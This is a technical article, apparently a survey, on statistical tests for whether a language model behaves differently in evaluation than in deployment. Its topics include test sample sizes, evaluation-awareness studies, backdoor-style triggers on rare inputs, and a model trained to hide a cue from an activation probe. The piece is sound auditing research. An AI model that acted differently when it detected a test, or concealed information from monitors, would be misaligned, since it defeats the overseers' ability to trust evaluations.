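They then set a tolerance of 0.0038, their estimate of how much a change in Llama 3's sampling settings alters its toxicity scores. With 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five versions fine-tuned on ordinary language tasks in every one of 24 runs. It detected a version less often as they raised the tolerance towards that version's estimated distance from the original. For one version, the test raised 3 false alarms in 24 runs at two tolerance values where it should have accepted the difference. This is only weak evidence of a problem, because a test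 with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would raise three or more about 12% of the time, and the distance was itself an estimate.

A translation experiment used an ε of about 0.0072, the estimated effect of adding examples to Llama 3's prompts, and compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 0.17 for Llama 3 and 0.30 for Aya. The test detected this large difference in nearly all 32 runs after 100 prompts.

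The test compares only scores, so the auditor needs a reliable way to score the behaviour in question. Richter and colleagues say this remains an open problem for some behaviours, such as deception, and that their test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only on special inputs. In Kaplan's 2026 experiments, reasoning before answering could also hide most of the change in a fine-tuned model's answers until Kaplan switched the reasoning off. A sequential test that scored only the answers with reasoning on could run for a very long time without detecting the change.

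## Has the model's behaviour changed, or only its inputs?

Even a correct rejection of P = Q doesn't show that a model behaves differently in deployment. Suppose a model refuses 55% of medical questions and 5% of all other requests, in both settings. If medical questions make up 10% of test prompts and 20% of user prompts, the model refuses 10% of the time in evaluation and 15% in deployment. These are the rates of the running example, so 683 outputs per side are enough to detect the difference with 80% power. P and Q do differ, but only because medical questions make up a larger share of user prompts.

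Engineers who monitor deployed classifiers have the same problem. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* that only some input shifts make a model less accurate, so monitors that look for any shift also raise alarms at harmless ones. Their monitor samples many slightly different versions of the classifier's last layer and records how often they disagree with the original. It raises an alarm only if they disagree unusually often on new inputs compared with familiar ones. The monitor doesn't need correct answers for the new inputs, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the inputs shift.

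### Equal outputs, equal pairs and equal behaviour

Write M_E(y | x) for the way the model answers prompt x in evaluation, and M_D(y | x) for the way it answers x in deployment. An auditor could test any of these hypotheses:

- Equal outputs: P(y) = Q(y) for every output y.
- Equal pairs: T(x) M_E(y | x) = U(x) M_D(y | x) for every prompt x and output y.
- Equal behaviour: M_E(y | x) = M_D(y | x) for every prompt x that occurs in both settings.

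Equal pairs means that neither the prompts nor the behaviour differ, so it implies both equal outputs and equal behaviour. Equal outputs implies neither of the others, as the medical example shows with a few changes:

| Setting | Medical share of prompts | Medical questions refused | Other requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 10% | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| Deployment, input shift only | 20% | 55% | 5% | 15% |
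| Deployment, behaviour shift only | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Deployment, both shifts | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |

When both shifts happen together, the model refuses medical questions much less often, but users ask more of them, so the overall refusal rate stays at 10% and counting refusals can't detect the change. Comparing whole replies would help, because a reply to a medical question usually mentions medicine. But for the same reason, whole replies would also differ if only the inputs had shifted.

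If prompts fall into a few known kinds, the auditor can compare evaluation and deployment outputs within each kind. To detect a fall in the refusal rate on medical questions from 55% to 30%, the auditor needs 58 medical questions per side, according to the refusal formula. Medical questions are only 10% of evaluation prompts and 20% of deployment prompts, so this takes about 580 evaluation outputs and 290 deployment outputs. But the medical questions that users ask may be harder or more alarming than those in the test. Finer categories reduce this problem but leave fewer outputs in each.

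The auditor also has to decide what x includes. If the weights and sampling settings are the same, a model has the same output distribution whenever its full input is the same. Any difference between evaluation and deployment outputs must then come from something in the input, such as a system prompt, a tool or a sentence announcing a test. If x includes all of this, there can be no behaviour shift by definition. The question only makes sense if x is the user's request without the surrounding text and tools that distinguish evaluation from deployment.

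### Why conditional tests need assumptions

A conditional two-sample test checks for equal behaviour while allowing the prompts to differ. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* proves that no such test can work without further assumptions when prompts and outputs are continuous vectors. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most α for every pair of distributions with equal behaviour, its power is also at most α against every alternative, at any sample size. This limit does not apply to ordinary permutation tests.

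A behaviour shift can look like a very fine input shift. One model might refuse more often in deployment because its behaviour has changed. A second model might behave the same way in both settings, but refuse more often when the 30th decimal of the prompt's first coordinate is odd. If that decimal is nearly always even in evaluation and odd in deployment, the two models produce almost indistinguishable data. A test might be sensitive to the 30th decimal, but for any given test there is a decimal place too fine to affect the result. Because the second model's behaviour hasn't changed, the test may reject for it with probability at most α, so it can't reject noticeably more often for the first.

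Text is discrete, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, and an auditor can directly compare replies to any prompt that occurs in both evaluation and deployment. If almost no prompts occur in both, the auditor has to assume something about how replies vary between prompts, typically that similar prompts get similar replies.

### Reweighting the deployment outputs

One approach gives each deployment output a weight that makes the deployment prompts resemble the evaluation prompts. The weight is the density ratio

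r(x) = T(x) / U(x)

In the medical example, r is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 for medical questions and 0.90/0.80 = 1.125 for the rest. With input shift only, the weighted refusal rate in deployment is

0.20 × 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.80 × 1.125 × 0.05 = 0.10

which matches evaluation. With both shifts it is 0.075, so the weighting also exposes the change that the overall rate concealed.

The kernel version compares prompt-output pairs v = (x, y). With subscript 1 for evaluation and 2 for deployment, it estimates

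MMD² = E k(v₁, v₁′) − 2 E r(x₂) k(v₁, v₂) + E r(x₂) r(x₂′) k(v₂, v₂′)

The auditor doesn't know r, but can estimate it by training a classifier to tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. Errors in this estimate can cause false alarms. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* therefore uses 80% of the data to estimate r and the rest for the test, then rotates the roles so that the outputs used for estimation also contribute to the test. Even so, on a superconductor dataset with 81 features, far fewer than a text embedding has, several tests raised too many false alarms when a linear classifier was used to estimate r. A more flexible classifier reduced the problem considerably.

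Ordinary shuffling gives the wrong threshold because outputs from different prompt distributions aren't exchangeable. *Nonparametric inference for ratios of densities* (2025) adapts the permutation test by building the estimated ratio into the shuffles, so only errors in that estimate can cause excess false alarms.

### What poor overlap costs

Reweighting can't compare behaviour on prompts that occur in only one setting. If a test prompt never occurs in deployment, the auditor has no deployment output to weight. A deployment prompt that never occurs in the tests gets a weight of zero, so the auditor learns nothing about how the model behaves on it.

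Partial overlap reduces the effective sample size, which is commonly approximated as n divided by the average of r² over deployment prompts. In the medical example that average is 1.0625, so 1,000 deployment outputs count as about 941.

The loss can be much larger. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* simulated prompts as vectors of ten normal coordinates, with four of the means differing by 1 between the two sides. The average of r² is e⁴, or about 55, so 1,000 outputs count as only 18. At the largest sample size, 2,000, the weighted MMD test had a power of 0.094, barely above its false-alarm rate of 0.070. When the prompts on both sides lay within a small cube, 1,000 outputs counted as about 730 and the power was 1.000. Better overlap only partly explains this improvement, because restricting the prompts also made the outputs less variable.

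Tests that avoid the ratio can do better when overlap is poor. Some test whether the label "evaluation" or "deployment" carries any information about the reply once the prompt is known. In the simulation with poor overlap, one test of this kind reached a power of 0.702, and a conditional version of MMD reached 0.490. But the first test lost power in another scenario, and no method was best in all three scenarios.

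### Sending the same prompts under two cues

An auditor who can query the model can avoid input shift by sending each prompt twice, once with a cue suggesting evaluation and once with one suggesting ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra et al., 2026) did this with four models in English and five Indic languages, using 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts per language. The deployment cue was "You are a helpful AI assistant." The explicit evaluation cue added that this was a formal safety evaluation and that unsafe responses would count as failures. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal or not, without seeing the cue.

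Google's Gemma-3-27B refused 71.9% of harmful English prompts with the deployment cue and 87.9% with the evaluation cue. It refused 32 prompts with the evaluation cue that it didn't refuse with the deployment cue, and no prompts switched the other way. Garg and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose label changed between cues. If the cue has no effect, each of the 32 switches is equally likely to go either way, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)³², or about 5 in ten billion.

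Far fewer prompts would have been enough. When all switches go the same way, six give a p-value of 0.031 and five give 0.0625, so the paired test needs at least six to reach significance at the 0.05 level. If each prompt switches with probability 32/199, or 16%, then 48 prompts (96 replies) give an 80% chance of at least six switches. An unpaired test with different prompts for each cue would need about 94 prompts per side, or 188 replies. The figure of 48 assumes that the true effect equals the observed one. If the true effect is 11.1 percentage points, the lower end of the study's 95% interval, the paired test needs about 70 prompts.

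Pairing helps because some prompts draw a refusal under either cue, and comparing each prompt with itself removes this variation. How much it helps depends on how many answers switch in each direction. For a rise in refusals from 10% to 15%:

| Switch to refusal | Switch away from refusal | Prompts for a paired test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 157 |
| 10% | 5% | about 470 |
| 13.5% | 8.5% | about 690 |

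In the last row, the two answers to a prompt are independent, so pairing has no benefit over the unpaired test, which needs 683 per side. Garg and colleagues had the model pick the most likely token at every step, which removes most random switching. With ordinary random sampling, some answers would switch by chance in each direction, and the paired test would need more prompts.

### What a deployment cue leaves out

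The paired test measures the effect of a cue, which may not equal the difference between evaluation and deployment. In the Indic-language study, prompts under the deployment cue still came from a dataset of harmful requests. A model may treat such prompts as a test regardless of the cue, which would make the measured gap too small. The explicit cue could also make the gap too large. It includes a warning that unsafe responses count as failures, which few real tests include, so the increase in refusals may partly come from the model following an implied instruction.

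A cue that suggests deployment can itself change a model's behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 12.2% of those framed as a real situation and 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader. Someone who compared only the last two would find a one-point gap between deployment and evaluation, and would miss that each framing lowered compliance by five or six points.

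Real use also involves long conversations, tools, system prompts and users who react to the replies. Garg and colleagues tested single requests, with reasoning switched off in the two models that had it. An auditor with access to logs can get closer to deployment by resending real user requests through the evaluation set-up and comparing each new reply with the logged reply to the same request. The model version and conversation history must still be the same on both sides, unless the auditor wants to count those as part of the setting.

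### How far can behaviour differ between settings?

Evaluation outputs alone can't show whether a model's behaviour has changed or only its inputs. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that good behaviour in tests is compatible with many policies that agree in the tests and diverge elsewhere. In the paper's example, a small Llama model fine-tuned to comply whenever the prompt openly signals an evaluation complies less reliably when the signal is only implicit. An auditor who collects more outputs under the open signal learns nothing about how the model behaves under the implicit one.

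If the inputs barely reveal the setting, there is a limit to how much the model's behaviour can differ between evaluation and deployment. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) expresses this limit using mutual information. Let R be the setting, with evaluation and deployment equally likely, let Z be everything the model receives as input, and let A be its output. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. It is 0 if Z reveals nothing and log 2 (about 0.69) if Z reveals the setting completely.

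The derivation has three steps:

1. The setting affects the output only through the input, so the output can't reveal more about the setting than the input does: I(A; R) ≤ I(Z; R).
2. The total variation distance between the outputs in the two settings is at most √(2 I(A; R)).
3. If each output causes a loss between 0 and B, the average losses differ by at most B times that distance.

Together these give

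|average loss in evaluation − average loss in deployment| ≤ B √(2 I(Z; R))

For refusal rates, B is 1. The bound guarantees a gap of at most five percentage points only if I(Z; R) is at most 0.00125. Once I(Z; R) reaches 0.5, the bound is at least 1, so it doesn't rule out any gap in refusal rates.

Working directly with total variation gives a tighter limit. The distance between the outputs can't exceed the distance between the inputs, and the best possible guess of the setting from an input is right with probability ½ plus half the distance between the inputs. Guaranteeing that the outputs differ by at most five points therefore requires inputs from which nobody could guess the setting correctly more than 52.5% of the time.

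Some of the assumptions matter in practice:

- The setting must act only through the input. This fails if the deployed model has different weights, a different sampling temperature or an extra filter on its outputs.
- Evaluation and deployment must be equally likely in the calculation of I(Z; R). If only 1% of inputs come from evaluation, I(Z; R) is at most 0.056 and the formula gives a limit of 0.33, even when every input reveals the setting and the true gap is 1.
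- The same output must cause the same loss in both settings. Santos-Grueiro defines a loss that can depend on the setting, but step 3 doesn't hold for such a loss. Deleting a file may be harmless in a test environment and costly in deployment, which creates a gap even if the model behaves identically.

The loss may depend on the prompt as well as the output, for example when complying is harmful for some requests but not others. The bound still holds, because a prompt-output pair contains no more information about the setting than the prompt alone. The bound therefore limits the combined effect of input shift and behaviour shift, but can't separate them.

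The bound is also hard to use. An auditor can't show that I(Z; R) is small just by training a classifier that fails to predict the setting, because a better classifier might succeed. Santos-Grueiro met a version of this problem when training a Qwen model to hide a cue from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The cue was whether the user was a scientist or a flat-Earther. As the training pressure increased, the probe's accuracy fell to about 50%. The information was evidently still there, because the model kept agreeing with the flat-Earther's false claim until the pressure was roughly twice as high.

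### Do models recognise tests, and does it change what they do?

Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to classify chat transcripts as evaluation or deployment, and scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random evaluation transcript above a random deployment one. Guessing gives 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance, and the best reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans in earlier work. An AUROC of 0.819 is possible only if the two sets of transcripts are at least 0.40 apart in total variation. For inputs like these, the information bound can't rule out that even a gap of 40 percentage points in outputs comes from the inputs alone.

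Much of this apparent recognition depends on whether a prompt looks like a benchmark question. When Nayan and colleagues tested both benchmark-style and casual wording in each setting, the best score fell to 0.622. The score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fell from 0.644 to 0.491.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the activations of six open models and found a direction that separates phrases about talking to a real user from phrases about talking to an evaluator. At the best layer of each model, this direction also separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7. Random directions didn't do this consistently, but the conversations and benchmark questions also differ in topic and format, so the result may partly reflect those differences. The models rarely mentioned being tested,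 with no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's replies to the benchmark.

A model's recognition that it is being tested is a poor guide to its behaviour. In the experiments by Nayan and colleagues, only 21 of 140 comparisons between a framed and a plain request showed a significant change in compliance, and only one of 15 correlations between their measures of awareness was significant. Garg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which models behaved much the same whether or not their outputs mentioned being tested. These results come mostly from open models of moderate size, and stronger models may differ. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often.

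The large effect in the Indic-language study came from an open announcement, and weaker cues had smaller effects. Averaged over all models and languages, the announcement raised refusals of harmful prompts by 13.8 points, while a note that a safety team would review the replies raised them by 7.1 and a note about logging for service quality by 2.5. The difference between the last two cues, which isolates the effect of mentioning a safety review, averaged 4.6 points, but after correction for multiple tests it was significant in only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and language. In English, Gemma-3-27B switched to refusing seven of the 199 prompts and stopped refusing three. If those are the true rates, a paired test needs about 970 prompts to detect the difference with 80% power, 20 times as many as for the open announcement.

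## What if the difference appears only on rare inputs?

A model can answer almost every prompt the same way in evaluation and deployment, yet behave differently on a few. A trigger is a prompt on which its behaviour changes. It can contain a secret phrase planted during training or a detail that distinguishes real use from a test, or it can be an ordinary input that the tests rarely include. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on a dataset with very little snow but driven only in a snowy region. Let p_eval be the probability that an evaluation prompt is a trigger, and p_dep the probability that a deployment prompt is one. For the car, p_eval is small and p_dep is close to 1.

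### How long it takes to meet a trigger

If prompts are independent, n evaluation prompts contain no trigger with probability (1 − p_eval)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−n p_eval). To meet at least one trigger with probability 1 − η, it is therefore enough to collect

n = ln(1/η) / p_eval

outputs. For p_eval = 0.001 and η = 0.05, this is about 3,000. The average wait is only 1,000, but one auditor in twenty has to wait about three times as long. Conversely, an auditor who sees no failure in n outputs can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

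Even when an input contains a trigger, the model may show the behaviour in only some of its replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests when it picked the most likely token at every step, but 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply when 10,000 replies were randomly sampled for each. If a trigger produces the behaviour in a share c of replies, p_eval in the formula becomes c × p_eval. With c = 0.01, the number of outputs needed rises from 3,000 to 300,000.

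### What evaluation outputs alone can't show

Srivastava proves that an auditor who sees only evaluation outputs can't avoid this wait by analysing them more cleverly. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that answers identically except on triggers, where the two models' outputs have nothing in common. Each output has a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the difference between the unsafe model's average loss on triggers and on other prompts. In deployment, the two models' average losses therefore differ by p_dep × L. The auditor has to estimate the average loss in deployment without knowing which model produced the outputs.

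1. Only triggers can reveal a difference, so the total variation distance between one evaluation output from each model is at most p_eval.
2. With probability (1 − p_eval)ⁿ, a sample of n prompts contains no trigger, and the two models then produce outputs with the same distribution. The distance between whole samples is therefore at most 1 − (1 − p_eval)ⁿ.
3. Le Cam's two-point method, which also gave the lower bound for kernel tests, turns this into an error floor. For at least one of the two models, the average error of any estimate is at least

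(p_dep L / 4) × (1 − p_eval)ⁿ

The 4 can be replaced by 2. Whenever both models would have produced the same outputs, the auditor gives the same estimate for both, so the errors for the two models add up to at least the whole gap.

Suppose p_eval = 0.0001, p_dep = 0.05 and L = 1. With 1,000 evaluation outputs, the sharper floor is 0.0226. An auditor who ignores the outputs and always reports the midpoint between the two possible losses has an error of 0.025, so the 1,000 outputs can reduce the worst-case error by only about a tenth. With 30,000 outputs, the floor falls to about 0.001, because a sample that large probably contains a trigger.

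Red-teamers, who search for failures on purpose, choose each prompt after reading the earlier replies. For them, Srivastava uses a random set of triggers that contains each possible prompt with probability p_eval. However the red-teamer chooses the next new prompt, its chance of being a trigger is still p_eval, so n prompts include a trigger with probability at most n × p_eval. The error floor is

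(p_eval L / 4) × (1 − n p_eval)

Choosing prompts cleverly doesn't help against the worst possible triggers, but the adaptive floor is much lower because it contains p_eval instead of p_dep. A random set of triggers covers, on average, the same share of deployment prompts as of evaluation prompts, so the unsafe model's extra loss in deployment averages only p_eval × L. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the adaptive floor is about 0.00002, about 500 times lower than the 0.0113 from the original formula with the 4.

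Srivastava also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, every input in deployment can be a trigger even though no efficient evaluator could find a trigger by querying the model.

These results concern the worst case, and Srivastava states that they don't imply typical trained models have hidden triggers of this kind. Real triggers may also be easier to guess than a random set, and an evaluator who guesses one can test it directly instead of waiting for it to appear in a random sample.

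### What deployment outputs change

The bounds assume that the auditor has no access to deployment data, whereas a two-sample test uses a sample of deployment outputs. For a 95% chance of encountering a trigger, the waiting-time formula gives about 60 deployment outputs at p_dep = 0.05 and about 30,000 evaluation outputs at p_eval = 0.0001. If one output is enough to identify the behaviour, the auditor therefore needs about 500 times as many outputs to find it in evaluation as in deployment.

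To show that the behaviour is more common in deployment, the auditor also needs some evaluation outputs, but far fewer than 30,000. Suppose the auditor decides in advance which behaviour to look for, collects 1,140 evaluation outputs and 60 deployment outputs, and finds a single example, in deployment. If P = Q, the example was equally likely to be any of the 1,200 outputs, so the one-sided p-value is 60/1,200 = 0.05. With these sample sizes, the test detects the difference about 94% of the time. The p-value isn't valid if the auditor chooses the behaviour after reading the 60 deployment outputs, because almost any sample contains something unusual.

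One of Srivastava's results is that an evaluator who can inspect a model's internals can estimate its deployment loss, but the result assumes the evaluator also has deployment samples. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, its guarantee requires about 39,500 samples each from evaluation and deployment, even if the inspection is always correct. If the auditor can score the loss of each output directly, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, guarantees the same accuracy with 738 deployment outputs and no access to the internals.

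Deployment outputs exist only after release, however, which may be too late if the behaviour is dangerous. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a partial solution in which developers take conversations from earlier deployments, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. If triggers are as common in the old conversations as they will be in new ones, this raises p_eval to p_dep, and 60 conversations are enough in the example. Simulation is hardest when the model uses tools, because developers may have to reconstruct files or websites that have since changed. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) points out that such simulation also loses resolution when events are rare enough. If p_dep itself is one in a million, meeting a trigger takes about three million conversations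 even in a perfect simulation.

### Why a general kernel test needs 1/ρ²

Let ρ be the share of deployment outputs that show the new behaviour. The number of outputs needed to see it once grows like 1/ρ. MMD is proportional to ρ by the earlier mixture rule, so the number a general kernel test needs grows like 1/ρ².

For example, suppose a model refuses 10% of requests in evaluation and complies with the rest. In deployment, a share ρ of its replies instead reveals a password, which never happens in evaluation. The auditor can count only these leaks, or run a kernel test with the indicator kernel on all three categories. Both tests in this table compare equal samples at the 5% level with 80% power, and the last column uses a rough normal approximation:

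| Share ρ | Outputs for a 95% chance of one leak | Per side, counting leaks | Per side, kernel test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 790 | 9,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 7,900 | 900,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 79,000 | 90 million |

Both tests compare the same P and Q, so the gap in required sample size comes entirely from the statistic. The kernel test adds up the squared changes in all three categories. The leaks contribute about 1.8ρ² to this sum, while chance variation in the refusal rate contributes an amount of order 1/n, so the test can detect the leaks only when n is larger than about 1/ρ². When the auditor counts only leaks, variation in refusals adds no noise, and about 8/ρ outputs per side are enough, as with the earlier rise in refusals from 0% to 0.1%.

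More generally, suppose a behaviour already occurs at a rate b in evaluation. In n deployment outputs, the difference adds about nρ examples, while chance moves the count by about √(nb), so the increase stands out when n is larger than about b/ρ². If b is below ρ, that threshold is less than 1/ρ, and the only requirement is enough outputs to see a few examples, which is a few times 1/ρ. A behaviour is therefore recognisable here if its background rate is well below ρ.

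A judge's false positives count towards the background rate. Suppose a judge catches every leak but also flags 1% of harmless replies. To detect ρ = 0.1%, the auditor needs about 166,000 outputs per side instead of 7,900. A person could solve this by checking the flagged replies, since 7,900 deployment outputs produce fewer than 90 flags.

A general test can also need fewer samples if it uses a different statistic. The scaled statistic of Chan and colleagues, for instance, reduces the noise from refusals enough to bring the number of samples needed in this example back to order 1/ρ. This works only if the leaks fall into one or a few categories. If every leak is worded differently and the test compares whole texts, the auditor still needs a judge or a kernel that groups the leaks together.

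### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict failures from samples too small to contain any. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a random reply to it shows the behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in a million almost always gets a harmless reply in a test, but it is a million times as likely to produce a failure as a prompt at one in a trillion. The measurements are therefore informative even if the auditor never sees a failure.

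The quantity to forecast is Q(n), the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. It approximates the highest elicitation probability among n deployment prompts. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each evaluation prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line between ψ and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high.
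3. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score, and convert it back into a probability.

Extreme value theory, the study of how maxima behave, explains the straight line. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, and the logarithm of the share above a given score is then nearly linear in the tail.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log Q by the same factor. Suppose one evaluation prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The factor is then 2/3, and the forecast elicitation probability is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

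To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In most experiments, the elicitation probability was the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate from token probabilities without sampling replies. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

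These tests covered at most three orders of magnitude, far less than the gap between a typical evaluation and billions of queries. They also drew evaluation and deployment prompts from the same distribution, so p_eval and p_dep were equal. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that the forecast is sensitive to chance because it relies on only ten scores.

### What the forecast needs

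Measuring elicitation probabilities takes many outputs if the behaviour can appear in many wordings. At 100 outputs per prompt, 1,000 prompts take 100,000 outputs, and most elicitation probabilities below 1% are still hard to tell from zero.

Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful replies more often, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and give harmless replies a weight of zero. The average weight estimates how often the original model would give a harmful reply. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary replies would include a harmful one only 5% of the time. The method requires access to the model's activations and token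 probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which also estimates the probabilities of individual rare events, suggests that such estimates could be used in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's replies. They work in stages, finding prompts that lead to moderately severe behaviour and then searching near them for more severe behaviour, and they multiply the probabilities of the stages. For example, four stages with a probability of one in ten each give a probability of one in 10,000. As few as 200 replies were enough to estimate how often models produce extremely long outputs. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

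Forecasting and staged search both depend on near misses, which are prompts that bring a model close to failure. Their scores show that worse prompts may exist. The triggers in Srivastava's proofs produce no near misses, because the unsafe model behaves exactly like the safe one on every prompt without a trigger.

### How the forecast has held up

Angell and colleagues applied extreme value theory to their estimates and report that they could accurately predict a model's average and worst-case harm on held-out queries.

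Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a less favourable result. They took real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat and scored each by the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst deployment prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. But for other WildChat scores, with 5,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the forecasts ranged on average from moderately too low to much too high.

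They trace the errors to three sources. Chance variation in the top ten scores usually makes the forecast too high. A tail that curves away from the straight line can push it either way. And if deployment contains a rare, risky kind of prompt that the evaluation set happens to lack, the forecast is too low. For n evaluation prompts and N deployment prompts, the probability of such a gap is

(1 − p_eval)ⁿ × (1 − (1 − p_dep)ᴺ)

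The first factor is the same as in Srivastava's error floor. With p_eval = 0.0001, p_dep = 0.05, 1,000 evaluation prompts and 100 deployment prompts, the probability that the failure appears in deployment but not in evaluation is 90%. It is also 90% with p_dep = 0.0001 and 100,000 deployment prompts. A forecast can therefore miss a rare kind of failure even when evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

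Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst scores follow the line. In an artificial task where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training needs samples that include the rare prompts, so it doesn't help with triggers nobody has anticipated.

They also prove that evaluation and deployment scores can have almost the same distribution while the forecast is too low by any amount. In their construction for N deployment prompts, a share of 2/N has much higher scores than any evaluation prompt would suggest. If N is a million, that share is two in a million, and an auditor would need to sample about 1.5 million deployment prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

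## How many samples have tests on language models needed?

In a 2024 study of hosted models, 250 short completions from each of two versions of a model were often enough to tell the versions apart. Gao and colleagues took 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and had the original and altered versions continue each one for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten completions per snippet from each version, a kernel test at the 5% significance level had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations they tried.

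Some of the altered models were quantized copies, which store weights in 16, 8 or 4 bits instead of 32 to reduce computation. Others added a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets software recognise the text later.

The test used the Hamming kernel, which compares texts position by position, but set the similarity between completions of different snippets to zero, so differences in topic added no noise. This works only because both sets of completions came from the same prompts. The result therefore applies only to those 25 prompts, which is why the 250 completions count as independent. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten sets of snippets to check that the result didn't depend on one set.

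The median hides large differences between models. With 250 completions per side, the test's power was:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
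| Phi-3 Mini | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the table can't be used to predict results for newer ones. Even the two Llama models with 8 billion parameters differ by a factor of ten in the last column.

Larger changes were easier to detect. The test detected a change in sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 at least 97% of the time. After Llama-3 8B was fine-tuned for one pass through 1,000 programming examples, the test detected the change in its Wikipedia completions more than half the time.

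### What the kernel and the length of the text changed

The indicator kernel almost never detected a difference on the Wikipedia task. Its power was 0.04 to 0.05 in a comparison where the Hamming kernel had 0.79 to 1.00, because 50-token continuations rarely repeat. On programming tasks, where models repeat themselves more, its power against a 4-bit copy rose to 0.77. A kernel based on edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another) had a power of only about 0.15 on Llama-3 8B. It computes similarity as exp(−distance), so two texts ten edits apart have a similarity of 0.00005, and the kernel behaves much like exact matching.

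The Hamming test's power to detect 16-bit copies rose only slowly with more completions, while other tests reached full power within 2,500 completions per side, the most the experiment used. The Hamming kernel isn't characteristic, and Gao and colleagues suggest that 16-bit copies differ from the original in ways it doesn't capture.

Gao and colleagues also varied completion length from 1 to 50 tokens while keeping 250 completions per side. Classical tests for categories improved slightly up to five tokens and then lost most of their power. The Hamming and all-substrings kernels lost much less power, but the all-substrings kernel was so slow that they ran only 20 simulations with it instead of 100.

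Companies usually return text rather than tokens, so an outside auditor may have to compare characters. The Hamming kernel is weaker on characters because one extra letter early in a reply shifts every later character by a position. For the 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B, power fell from 0.79 with tokens to 0.30 with characters, but rose to 0.96 with 1,250 completions per side.

Adding completions from only one model helped much less. When Gao and colleagues kept 250 completions from the altered model and increased the other sample to as many as 10,000, the power of the kernel tests rose only slightly, as the earlier limit for fixed kernels predicts.

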